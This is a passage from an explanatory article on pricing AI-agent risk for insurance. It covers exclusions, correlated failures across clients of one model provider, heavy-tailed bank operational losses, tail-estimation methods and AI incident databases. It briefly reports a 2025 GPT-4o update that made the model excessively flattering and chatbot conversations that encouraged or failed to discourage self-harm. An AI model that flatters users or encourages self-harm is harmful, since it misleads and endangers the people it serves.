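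In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, charging every customer the same price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while a price based on traces missed by $569. Much of this improvement is built into the test, because the "true" losses come from the researchers' own rules, which use the same information as the trace-based price. The result shows how much a flat price leaves out, but not whether either price would match real claims.

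Xu and colleagues borrowed their severity data, using 31 public cases to set the dollar scale. They used 10,037 records from a public database of security incidents to check that their categories covered the main kinds of loss. In a manual review, experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which Xu and colleagues say supports the labels but not the dollar amounts. Deciding how much weight to give borrowed data once an insurer has some of its own is a separate statistical problem.

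An insurer must charge more than the expected loss to have money for bad years. Xu and colleagues add a multiple of the expected shortfall, which here is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. With a multiple of 1, premiums covered claims and administrative costs 79.8% of the time, up from 4.5% without the addition. The insurance also became more expensive, and fewer customers bought it.

A market simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) includes a similar charge. The simulated insurer estimates an ordinary expected loss and a loss under stress, then multiplies the stress loss by 2.56 to allow for the tail. Prices also rise after recent claims. The multiplier is an assumption of the simulation, so it is not evidence of what a real insurer should charge.

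### What insurers exclude

Insurers can also decline to cover a loss they cannot price. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some policies explicitly cover AI failures, including false statements by chatbots and models that perform worse over time. Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves customers and insurers to argue about whether a loss is covered. The study relies on public materials such as product pages, so it shows what insurers advertise and may overstate what they would pay.

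More American insurers are excluding AI losses from general liability policies. Since January 2026, standard forms have allowed them to remove losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence". According to Trout and colleagues, insurers including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial have filed their own versions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Separate AI policies are available with limits of up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues say the largest companies will need ten to a hundred times as much.

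Insurers also exclude failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. This exclusion can be hard to apply. If an agent gives a customer false information, it is often impossible to tell without detailed logs whether the fault lies in the model or in how the insured company's developers set it up.

### When one model fails for many clients

Insurers exclude these failures because they break the assumption of independence. Gomes notes that when customers' costs are independent, the standard deviation of the total cost, as a share of its mean, is proportional to 1/√*n* for *n* customers. An insurer that fully covers 10,000 companies like the one in the earlier example should expect about 1,000 large losses a year, and its total cost would usually be within 6% of $1.1 billion.

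Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and the large losses come from a flaw that has a 10% chance each year of hitting every company at once. Each company's expected loss is still $109,900. But in nine years out of ten the insurer pays about $100 million, and in the tenth it pays about $10.1 billion.

Adding customers does not remove the risk from a shared failure. Xu and colleagues show that if such a failure has probability *q* each year and raises the average customer's expected loss by *g*, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*g*² as the number of customers grows. With *q* = 0.1 and *g* = $1 million, the standard deviation of that average approaches $300,000. If losses were independent across 10,000 customers, it would be about $3,200.

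The example is extreme, but many companies do share the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for business access to models. They cite a 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI withdrew about a week later. As Leung and colleagues recount, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many customers.

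Correlation is probably less than perfect, because many developers keep a backup model from another provider and providers can often fix a flaw quickly. Trout and colleagues judge that the risk is currently low, or manageable through exclusions and low limits, but expect it to grow as companies depend on AI for more important work.

Shared failures also make the count *N* ambiguous. If one bad dataset leads to 500 similar false statements, they might count as 500 losses under a policy, each with its own deductible and limit, or as a single loss. Insurers write clauses to settle this, but courts have often disagreed about what counts as one event. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two.

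Insurers have covered new and potentially catastrophic risks before. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines their record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concludes that they have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. Part of the evidence is loss ratios, or claims divided by premiums. A ratio above 90% suggests that premiums are too low or claims unexpectedly high, and one below 40% suggests premiums may be too high.

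Loss ratios are weak evidence when the main danger is a rare shared failure. If the insurer in the example charged each company only $15,000, about a seventh of the expected cost, it would collect $150 million a year and still have a healthy loss ratio of 66% in nine years out of ten.

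## Why a few large losses dominate in banks' operational loss data

In the examples so far, every severe loss has been $1 million. Real losses vary in size, and the next severe one may be many times larger than any on record. Banks have unusually good data on this problem because they record their operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. These losses range from small frauds to the $6 billion that Société Générale lost to fraudulent trading. A costly mistake by a bank's AI system would normally count as an operational loss too.

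### The Pareto law

Large losses often follow the Pareto law, under which the probability that a loss *X* exceeds *x* is:

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α, for *x* ≥ *m*

Here *m* is the smallest loss, and α determines how quickly larger losses become rare. A loss ten times as large is ten times as rare when α is 1 and a hundred times as rare when α is 2. The tail index ξ is 1/α, so a heavier tail has a larger ξ. An exponential tail falls much faster, making a loss of 20 times the average about 22,000 times as rare as a loss of 10 times the average.

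The mean loss is finite only if α is above 1. If we divide the losses into bands from *m* to 2*m*, 2*m* to 4*m*, and so on, the losses in each band are twice as large as those in the band below and 2^(−α) times as likely, so each band adds 2^(1−α) times as much to the mean. If α is above 1, these contributions shrink and the mean is α*m*/(α − 1). If α is 1, every band adds the same amount and the sum grows without limit. The variance depends on squared losses, which quadruple from one band to the next, so it is finite only if α is above 2.

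A simple calculation can produce a quantity with an infinite mean. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the example of dividing 1 by a number picked at random between 0 and 1. The result follows the Pareto law with α = 1.

The same law determines how much of the total comes from the largest losses. A fraction *p* of losses exceeds the threshold *m* × *p*^(−1/α). These losses follow the same law, with the same α and the threshold in place of *m*, so their mean is *p*^(−1/α) times the overall mean. They therefore make up *p* × *p*^(−1/α), or *p*^(1−1/α), of the total.

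| α | ξ | Mean | Variance | Share of total from the largest 1% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.5*m* | Finite | 5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2*m* | Infinite | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 3*m* | Infinite | 22% |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 21*m* | Infinite | 80% |
| 1 or less | 1 or more | Infinite | Infinite | Not defined |

### Why past averages are usually too low

When α is 1.05, about 72% of the mean comes from losses so large that a record of 1,000 losses contains only one of them on average. As with the insurer's ten-year record earlier, the chance that it contains none is about 37%, and the average loss is then around 6*m* instead of 21*m*. Even a record that contains one usually has an average below 21*m*, because only an enormous loss can pull the average of 1,000 losses up that far. The few records with a loss that enormous have averages far above 21*m*.

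Chen and Wang explain that the sum of many heavy-tailed losses approaches one of a family called stable distributions, rather than a normal distribution. For α between 1 and 2, the formula for these distributions implies that the average of a large sample falls below the true mean with a probability close to 1/α, which is 67% when α is 1.5 and 95% when α is 1.05. When the mean is infinite, any sample average is too low, and it tends to keep rising as data accumulate.

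In *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, Cirillo and Taleb (2016) simulated 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8, cut off at 100 million so that the mean was finite. The sample average was 3,516, about 60% of the true mean of 5,940. When they repeated this 1,000 times, the averages varied widely, but their mean was 5,882. The sample average is therefore right on average, but a bank has only one loss history, and the average from that history may be far from the true mean.

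### Moscadelli's estimates for eight business lines

In 2002 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, collected records of more than 47,000 operational losses for 2001 from 89 banks in 19 countries. In *The modelling of operational risk*, a Bank of Italy working paper, Moscadelli (2004) pooled these losses within each of eight business lines and compared ways of modeling the largest ones. A generalized Pareto distribution fit the losses above a high threshold well. This distribution has a Pareto tail when its shape parameter ξ is above zero.

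Cirillo and Taleb report the exact estimate for six of the lines and say that the other two were also above 1:

| Business line | Estimated ξ | Fitted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banking | 1.39 | Infinite |
| Payment and settlement | 1.23 | Infinite |
| Corporate finance | 1.19 | Infinite |
| Trading and sales | 1.17 | Infinite |
| Retail banking | Above 1 | Infinite |
| Agency services | Above 1 | Infinite |
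| Retail brokerage | 0.98 | Finite |
| Asset management | 0.85 | Finite |

It is less clear how many of these means are infinite. Cirillo and Taleb say that ξ is significantly above 1 in corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement, while Chen and Wang count only two such lines. Even two may be too many, given the standard errors of ξ, which are roughly (1 + ξ)/√*k* for *k* losses above the threshold. Corporate finance had only 42 such losses, which gives a standard error of 0.34, so its estimate of 1.19 is easily compatible with a finite mean. Trading and sales had 512, and its estimate is about 1.8 standard errors above 1. The case for infinite variance is much stronger, since the trading and sales estimate is about seven standard errors above 0.5.

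The year of the data may also affect the estimates. According to the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), commercial banking accounted for 35% of the money lost in the 2001 data, largely because of damage to physical assets. The Committee links the unusual scale of that damage to the September 11 attacks. The attacks may therefore have contributed a good deal to commercial banking's ξ estimate, which is the highest in the table.

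### Later collections

The Basel Committee gathered 10.6 million losses from 119 banks, worth €59.6 billion, for its 2008 exercise. Losses of at least €20,000 made up 1.6% of the total by number and 90% by value. The largest 20 losses cost €17.6 billion, or 29.5% of the total value. If the 171,882 losses of at least €20,000 followed the Pareto law exactly, the top 20's share would imply a ξ of about 0.88. This estimate is rough, because the share held by the largest losses varies a lot between samples, but it is close to the lower end of Moscadelli's range.

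The number of losses in a business line was a poor guide to their total cost. Among losses of at least €20,000, retail banking had 56% of the count and 32% of the cost. Corporate finance had less than 3% of the count but 28% of the cost, up from 2% of the cost in the 2001 data. The Committee thinks the increase probably reflects some large losses since the earlier exercise. Accounting fraud at several corporate clients of North American banks had caused a few very large losses in 2002.

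The most recent industry figures come from ORX, an association through which financial firms share loss data. Its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) draws on 79 banks and a database of 1,292,110 events that cost €674 billion in total, an average of about €520,000 per event. Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

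The largest losses still account for much of the total in these newer data. The trade publication Financial IT reported ORX figures showing that the ten largest losses made up between 20% and 40% of the total over the six years to 2021. In 2021 they cost €5.9 billion, or 29% of the total. The average loss that year was €236,717, which implies about 86,000 losses in all.

Such concentration makes annual totals hard to interpret. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reports that the association's member banks lost €13.8 billion in 2024, 42% less than their average over the previous five years. ORX takes this as a sign of better risk management. It may be right, since the number of losses was also 19% lower than in 2019, but a total can fall that much just because a year had few very large losses.

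### What an infinite mean would do to a bank's model

*Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) examines what estimates like Moscadelli's would mean for banks that model their own losses. The LDA, or loss distribution approach, is the banks' version of the frequency-severity model. Under such estimates, a single business line can dominate the whole bank's losses. The bank's mean loss is the sum of the mean losses of its business lines, so it is infinite if any one line's mean is infinite.

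The business line with the heaviest tail also makes up a growing share of the losses above a threshold as that threshold rises. Suppose asset management, with ξ = 0.85, has ten times as many losses above €1 million as commercial banking, with ξ = 1.39. If both follow the Pareto law, commercial banking has more losses than asset management above about €150 million.

Within a line, one loss can dominate a whole year. If a bank expects λ losses a year, the probability that the annual total *L* exceeds a very high level *x* is approximately the expected number of single losses above *x*:

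P(*L* > *x*) ≈ λP(*X* > *x*)

A disastrous year is therefore usually a year with one disastrous loss, which Neslehová and colleagues call the "one loss causes ruin" problem. A bank's value at risk is the loss it has only a small, stated probability, *q*, of exceeding over a stated period. For Pareto losses, the approximation gives an annual value at risk of *m*(λ/*q*)^ξ.

If a bank has 100 losses a year above €20,000 and *q* is 0.1%, the level in the capital rules of the time, its value at risk is about €630 million when ξ is 0.9 and €20 billion when ξ is 1.2. Both values of ξ are within the range of Moscadelli's estimates.

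An infinite mean also reverses the usual benefit of spreading risk. Suppose ten companies each face one independent Pareto loss and agree to share all ten losses equally. Each company's bill then exceeds a high level *x* mainly when one of the losses exceeds 10*x*. Each loss is 10^(−α) times as likely to exceed 10*x* as to exceed *x*, but there are ten losses, so sharing multiplies the chance of a bill above *x* by about 10^(1−α). That chance falls by 90% when α = 2 but rises by 58% when α = 0.8, where the mean is infinite.

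The value at risk of all ten losses together is about 10^ξ times that of one. With α = 0.8 (ξ = 1.25), that is nearly 18 times, so adding up the ten separate values at risk would greatly understate the risk. Sharing independent infinite-mean Pareto losses raises the chance of exceeding every level that matters, including quite low ones. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that not sharing such losses is better under any well-defined risk measure that counts larger losses as worse.

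### How another distribution changes the answer

Dutta and Perry, in a 2006 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, got a very different result from American loss data collected in 2004. They used the g-and-h distribution, which transforms a standard normal variable *Z*:

*X* = *a* + *b* × ((e^(*gZ*) − 1)/*g*) × e^(*hZ*²/2)

The constants *a* and *b* set the location and scale, *g* controls the skewness, and *h* controls the weight of the tail. When *h* is zero, the result is a shifted lognormal distribution. When *h* is positive, the tail index ξ equals *h*. Dutta and Perry's estimates of *h* for whole banks were between 0.10 and 0.35, so both the mean and the variance were finite.

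Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger (2007), in *The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, investigated why the two methods disagreed so much. They found that the tail of a g-and-h distribution approaches the generalized Pareto shape extremely slowly, so over the range of losses a bank might observe, it looks much heavier than it eventually becomes. With *g* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, which are typical of Dutta and Perry's estimates, a one-in-100,000 loss is about 25 times as large as a one-in-1,000 loss. A Pareto tail with ξ = 0.2 would give a ratio of only 2.5, while one with ξ = 0.7 would give 25.

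Degen and colleagues tested this by simulating 100 samples of 2,000 losses each. With the same values of *g* and *h*, a common estimator of ξ had a typical error of nearly 400%. Even a million losses did not prevent the mistake. In one simulation with *g* = 4 and *h* = 0.2, the estimate held steady at 1.2, which would indicate an infinite mean, although the true ξ was 0.2.

This shows that data with a finite mean can appear to have an infinite one, but it doesn't fully explain Moscadelli's results. A *g* of 4 is well above the range of 1.79 to 2.30 that Dutta and Perry found. With a million losses and a more typical *g* of 2, the same estimator gave about 0.7, which is wrong but still indicates a finite mean. The two studies also used different data, with Moscadelli pooling losses from banks in many countries.

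The choice of distribution matters most for the largest losses. Degen and colleagues fitted both models to 2,167 Danish fire insurance losses. The models' estimates of the amount that 1% of losses exceed differed by less than 1%, but the generalized Pareto estimate was 19% higher for the amount that 0.1% exceed.

Even if losses had a finite mean, some of the problems that Neslehová and colleagues described would remain. Under the g-and-h distribution, a very large total still usually comes from one very large loss. The value at risk of combined losses can also exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Degen and colleagues found this at every confidence level below about 99.4% when they simulated two independent losses with *g* = 2.4 and *h* = 0.2. At higher levels, the combined value at risk was less than the sum. When the losses were correlated, it exceeded the sum up to a higher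 confidence level.

### If losses have an upper limit

Cirillo and Taleb object to infinite means for a simpler reason. A bank cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $10 billion, a $15 billion loss ruins it as completely as a $10 billion loss, so a model of the bank's own losses can stop at $10 billion. A distribution with an upper limit has a finite mean. The data may look unlimited because the recorded losses are far below the limit.

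Their method stretches the scale of losses so that the limit moves to infinity. If *Y* is a loss between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *H*, the transformed loss is:

*Z* = *L* − *H* ln((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*))

If a bank is worth €100 billion and *L* is close to zero, a €1 billion loss becomes €1.005 billion, a €50 billion loss becomes €69 billion, and a €99 billion loss becomes €461 billion. Ordinary losses hardly change. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail of *Z*, which has no upper limit, and then reverses the transformation to calculate the mean and expected shortfall of *Y*. Both are finite even if ξ is above 1.

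Cirillo and Taleb could apply the transformation to Moscadelli's published estimates without the original records, because it barely changes the losses in the data. They set *H* at €100 billion. Moscadelli had used median shortfall, the median of the losses above the value at risk, because the expected shortfall was infinite.

| Business line | 99% value at risk | Moscadelli's median shortfall | Expected shortfall with the limit |
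|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | €9.7 million | €19.0 million | €191 million |
| Trading and sales | €3.2 million | €8.0 million | €70 million |
| Payment and settlement | €1.5 million | €3.9 million | €51 million |

The limit makes the expected shortfall finite, but it is still about nine to 13 times the median shortfall because the average includes rare losses far above the median. The value at risk is almost the same with or without the limit, so a remote limit barely changes how risks combine at that level.

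The results are not very sensitive to the exact limit. Halving *H* to €50 billion lowers the expected shortfall for corporate finance from €191 million to €166 million. In the simulation with a true mean of 5,940, the method estimated the mean at 5,922. The test was favorable because Cirillo and Taleb knew the correct limit and had generated the losses from a Pareto distribution.

Chen and Wang agree that financial losses are finite but defend infinite-mean models. They argue that such models often fit the data better, and that imposing a limit or a lighter tail can give unstable or misleading results. The disagreement is partly about whose losses the model covers. A bank's value naturally limits what the bank itself can lose, but Cirillo and Taleb leave out losses that spread through the financial system, which could be much larger.

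## Estimating the tail from few observed incidents

Moscadelli had 512 large losses in trading and sales, too few to settle whether that business line's mean loss was infinite. A company that runs AI agents might have a few dozen large losses, or none. Analysts can estimate a tail from large losses alone, but with so few, the estimate depends heavily on other information, such as other companies' losses or experts' judgment. For AI, much of that information comes from public incident databases, which have serious biases.

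### Peaks over threshold

Moscadelli uses the peaks-over-threshold method. The analyst chooses a high threshold *u*, discards the losses below it, and subtracts *u* from each remaining loss to get its excess. The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses and checks that the fit holds at other thresholds. With the fitted distribution, the analyst can extrapolate to losses larger than any on record.

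Under the generalized Pareto distribution, the chance that an excess is larger than *y* is:

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ is in dollars, and ξ is the tail index. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−*y*/σ). When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ.

The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem justifies using this distribution. As the threshold rises towards the largest possible loss, the distribution of the suitably rescaled excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution. According to *Extremes and regular variation* (2020), this happens if and only if the rescaled maximum of a growing sample also approaches a limiting distribution. Most familiar continuous distributions meet this condition, including the normal, lognormal and Pareto. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the distribution of the smaller losses.

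The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular threshold is high enough. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) points out that the limit for normally distributed data is ξ = 0, but convergence is so slow that fits in practice give a negative ξ. Degen and colleagues found the opposite error with the g-and-h distribution. The basic method also assumes that the distribution of losses stays the same over time and that large losses don't cluster. It needs a numerical measure of severity, because a four-level scale has no excesses to fit.

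If *k* of *n* losses exceed *u*, the estimated chance that a loss exceeds a higher level *x* is:

P(*X* > *x*) ≈ (*k*/*n*) × (1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose 25 of a company's 500 losses exceed $100,000, and the fit gives σ = $80,000 and ξ = 0.8. The chance that a loss exceeds $10 million is then 0.05 × 100^(−1.25), or about one in 6,300. The company has recorded only 500 losses, so this figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

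### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold lets in ordinary losses that may not follow the tail's pattern, while a high one leaves too few losses to fit. The usual checks rely on a property called threshold stability. If excesses over *u* follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so do excesses over any higher threshold *v*, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(*v* − *u*). When ξ is below 1, the average excess over *v* is:

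*e*(*v*) = (σ + ξ(*v* − *u*))/(1 − ξ)

For a generalized Pareto tail, the average excess plotted against the threshold is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line is flat for an exponential tail and rises by $4 for every $1 of threshold when ξ is 0.8. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) explains that only generalized Pareto distributions produce a straight line, so analysts look for the threshold above which the plot becomes straight. But the formula assumes a finite mean, so a straight plot is poor evidence that the mean is finite.

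Another check is to refit the distribution at many thresholds and look for a range where ξ stays roughly constant. However, estimates at neighboring thresholds use mostly the same data, so they tend to agree even when the model is wrong.

Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and apply them to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from summers in Padua between 1878 and 2016. The average-excess plot seems to settle near 50 millimeters, but an automated version of the same check picked 13.58 millimeters, the lowest candidate threshold. These results differ widely even with 139 summers of data, so an analyst with only 25 losses has little basis for choosing a threshold. They suggest keeping at least about 20 observations above the threshold, which means the company in the example could raise its threshold past only five losses.

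### The Hill estimator

For tails that are known to be heavy, there is a simpler estimate of ξ. If losses above *u* follow the Pareto law, the chance that ln(*X*/*u*) exceeds *t* is e^(−*t*/ξ). This is an exponential distribution with mean ξ, so the average of the logarithms estimates ξ:

ξ ≈ (1/*k*) × [ln(*X*₁/*u*) + … + ln(*X*ₖ/*u*)]

Here *X*₁ to *X*ₖ are the *k* largest losses, and the threshold *u* is the next largest. If three losses are 2, 3 and 10 times the threshold, the logarithms of those ratios are 0.69, 1.10 and 2.30, and the estimate of ξ is their mean, 1.36. A small share *p* of all losses then exceeds about *u*(*k*/(*pn*))^ξ.

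This estimator, published by Hill in 1975, has a large-sample standard error of ξ/√*k*, compared with (1 + ξ)/√*k* for the generalized Pareto fit. It is more precise because it assumes a Pareto tail, and its estimate of ξ is always positive. For the largest 5% of losses from an exponential distribution, it averages about 0.26 in large samples, although the true ξ is zero. Adding a fixed amount to every loss changes the Hill estimate but not the generalized Pareto estimate. On the Padua data, Belzile and Davison found that Hill's estimator gave much higher estimates than the other methods, and that the once-in-100-years daily rainfall implied by the Hill estimates kept rising as more days were included.

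### What 25 large losses can show

For the company with 25 excesses and an estimated ξ of 0.8, the standard error is (1 + 0.8)/√25 = 0.36. The 95% interval is 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.36, or about 0.1 to 1.5, which ranges from a nearly exponential tail to one with an infinite mean.

| ξ | Average of losses above $100,000 | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 million | Chance that a loss exceeds $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
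| 0.1 | $189,000 | 1 in 38,000 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 0.8 | $500,000 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 1.5 | Infinite | 1 in 140 | 1 in 650 |

The table keeps σ at $80,000 throughout. In a real fit, a higher ξ tends to come with a lower σ, which narrows the range. Even with that narrowing, the highest and lowest estimates for $10 million differ by a factor of more than 100 million.

The interval is rough because the formula comes from large-sample theory. Belzile and Davison warn that in small samples the estimates can be badly biased and the normal approximation poor. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated ξ at 0.69 from 100 excesses in a pilot test on language-model outputs. The formula would give an interval of 0.36 to 1.02, but resampling the data gave 0.24 to 1.00.

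More data would narrow the interval slowly. If the estimate stayed at 0.8, the company would need about 310 excesses before the interval excluded an infinite mean. At its current rate of one large loss in 20, it would have to record about 6,200 losses. Comparing two systems takes even more data. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two nearly exponential tails requires at least 1,570 excesses from each system.

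The number of observations also limits how far into the tail an analyst can estimate average losses. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) examines Pareto models, assuming only that the mean is finite. With *N* observations, an analyst generally can't claim a reliable expected shortfall (the average loss in the tail) for probabilities below some constant divided by *N*. This is a best case because it assumes that the Pareto model is right.

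### Borrowing other companies' losses

Actuaries have long dealt with small samples by mixing a customer's own record with data from similar customers. The method is called credibility weighting:

estimate = *Z* × own estimate + (1 − *Z*) × pooled estimate, where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the amount of the customer's own data. The constant *k* is the variance of a single observation within one customer, divided by the variance of the true values across customers. If customers are similar, *k* is large and the pooled data get most of the weight.

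Suppose other companies' losses give an average ξ of 0.5, and the true values vary between companies with a standard deviation of 0.2. One excess contributes a variance of about (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25, so *k* = 2.25/0.2² ≈ 56. With 25 excesses, *Z* = 25/(25 + 56) ≈ 0.31, and the combined estimate is 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59. If both the average and the spread are right, the 95% range narrows to about 0.27 to 0.92, which excludes an infinite mean (ξ ≥ 1). The company's own losses could not exclude one, so this conclusion depends on how comparable the other companies are.

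*A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (2009) applies this approach to banks' rare large losses and adds expert opinion as a third source. According to the paper, banks often estimate frequency from their own records only, but severity from both internal and external losses. The same division seems sensible for AI, because how often an agent fails depends on its safeguards, while the cost of a deleted database may be similar at many companies.

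Pooling requires companies to share data about their losses. Trout and colleagues say cyber insurers kept their data to themselves for years, until major insurers formed a data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, in 2021. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers could share data more easily, because figures such as how often a model makes things up do not help attackers or identify anyone.

### Priors from industry data and engineering evidence

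Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the new data arrive. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) builds priors for frequency and severity from industry losses, then updates them with a bank's own losses and experts' opinions.

The arithmetic is easiest for frequency. If the number of severe losses follows a Poisson distribution and the prior for its annual rate is a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, the updated estimate of the rate after *N* losses in *T* years is (*a* + *N*)/(*b* + *T*). Suppose industry data suggest one severe loss every two years, and the analyst gives that figure the weight of four years of experience, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 4. After three years without a severe loss, the estimate is 2/7 per year, or one severe loss every 3.5 years. This is credibility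 weighting again, with *Z* = 3/(3 + 4). The weak point is the four-year weight, which the analyst has to justify.

Software engineers have developed a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, for systems that must almost never fail. As *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, the assessor states only beliefs that earlier evidence can justify. The method then uses the worst prior consistent with those beliefs.

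For example, engineers might be at least 80% confident, from the design and earlier checks, that an agent's probability of severe failure is no more than ε = 1 in 100,000. They want to show that it is no more than *b* = 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts 80% of the probability exactly at ε and the other 20% just above *b*. If θ is the initial confidence, then after *n* independent trials without a severe failure the engineers' confidence is at least:

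θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after about 17,300 clean trials, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the initial confidence is only 50%, it takes about 32,700. The method saves a lot of testing when the engineers have good evidence beforehand, but setting θ too high makes the result too optimistic, even if the rest of the calculation is conservative. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the same approach to tests that may not be independent.

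After fixing a failure, developers also have to decide whether to keep the earlier results or restart the count. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to keep the earlier results and assume that the fix changed nothing, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts.

Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 trials, and its developer attempts a fix and wants a 90% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 trials. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the developer needs about 9,000 clean trials after the fix if they discard the earlier results, or about 17,500 if they keep them. Even 17,500 would be too few if the fix made the agent worse.

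### Expert scenarios and near misses

Experts can describe severe losses that have never happened. To turn a scenario into numbers, an analyst can ask how often a loss of at least a given size will occur. If experts expect losses above *x*₁ once in *T*₁ years and above *x*₂ once in *T*₂ years, the Pareto law gives:

ξ = ln(*x*₂/*x*₁)/ln(*T*₂/*T*₁)

Suppose experts expect a $1 million loss every five years and a $5 million loss every 50 years. Then the tail's shape parameter, ξ, is 0.70. If they put the 50-year loss at $20 million instead, ξ is 1.30 and the mean loss is infinite. Few experts could say with confidence which 50-year figure is right.

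Experts have sometimes estimated the frequency of rare incidents well from little data. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' result is encouraging, but the two expert groups differed by a factor of 50.

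One safeguard is to decide beforehand when not to make an estimate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, ask experts for a range only when no public data support an estimate. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, their framework gives no estimate.

Near misses are more common than losses, so they are easier to count. The rate of severe losses is the rate of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss turns into a loss. Suppose staff catch 300 wrong payments by an agent in a year. The standard error of that count is about 6%. If one wrong payment in 100 gets past the staff, the company should expect about three losses a year, but if it is one in 1,000, the company should expect 0.3. The main uncertainty is now the staff's error rate, which may be as hard to measure as the rate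 of losses. Near misses may also differ from real losses, since the payments that staff catch are probably the more obvious mistakes.

People have little reason to report a near miss unless reporting is safe. Trout and colleagues propose a database at NIST, the US standards agency, for voluntary, anonymous reports about AI, modeled on the system NASA runs for aviation.

### Upper limits on a loss

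Knowing the maximum can help more than collecting more data. Cirillo and Taleb's upper limit keeps the mean finite whatever the estimate of ξ. They introduced it in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) and later applied it to banks.

An insurance contract sets the limit directly. With a deductible equal to the threshold *u* and a limit of *c*, the insurer's average payment for each loss above the threshold is:

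σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 − (1 + ξ*c*/σ)^(1 − 1/ξ)]

In the example, with a $1 million limit, this gives $89,000 if ξ is 0.1, $180,000 if it is 0.8, and $272,000 if it is 1.5. Without the limit, the last figure would be infinite. An insurer could handle this threefold uncertainty by charging for the worst of the three cases.

Any loss above the insurer's limit still falls on the company or on the people harmed. Technical limits also leave some losses uncapped. An agent that can't make a payment above $10,000 can still make many payments, or do damage unrelated to payments.

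### What AI incident databases collect

According to Xu and colleagues, AI agents have no closed claim histories yet, so public incident reports are the main record. Mengesha and colleagues compare two of the best-known databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The counts are from around May 2026.

| | AIID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
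| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Events that led to listed harms, with possible future harms kept separately as hazards |
| How reports arrive | Contributors submit them and human editors review them | A language model sorts clusters of news articles |
| A source of error | 123 named contributors sent 84% of submissions | Articles more than four days apart may count as separate events |

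Neither count is a sample that can be used to estimate a tail. An entry may describe one person's death, a safety test, or a pattern that affects thousands of people. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for American chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations covered by those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mostly because of two broad reports. Mengesha and colleagues also found 77 matches for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

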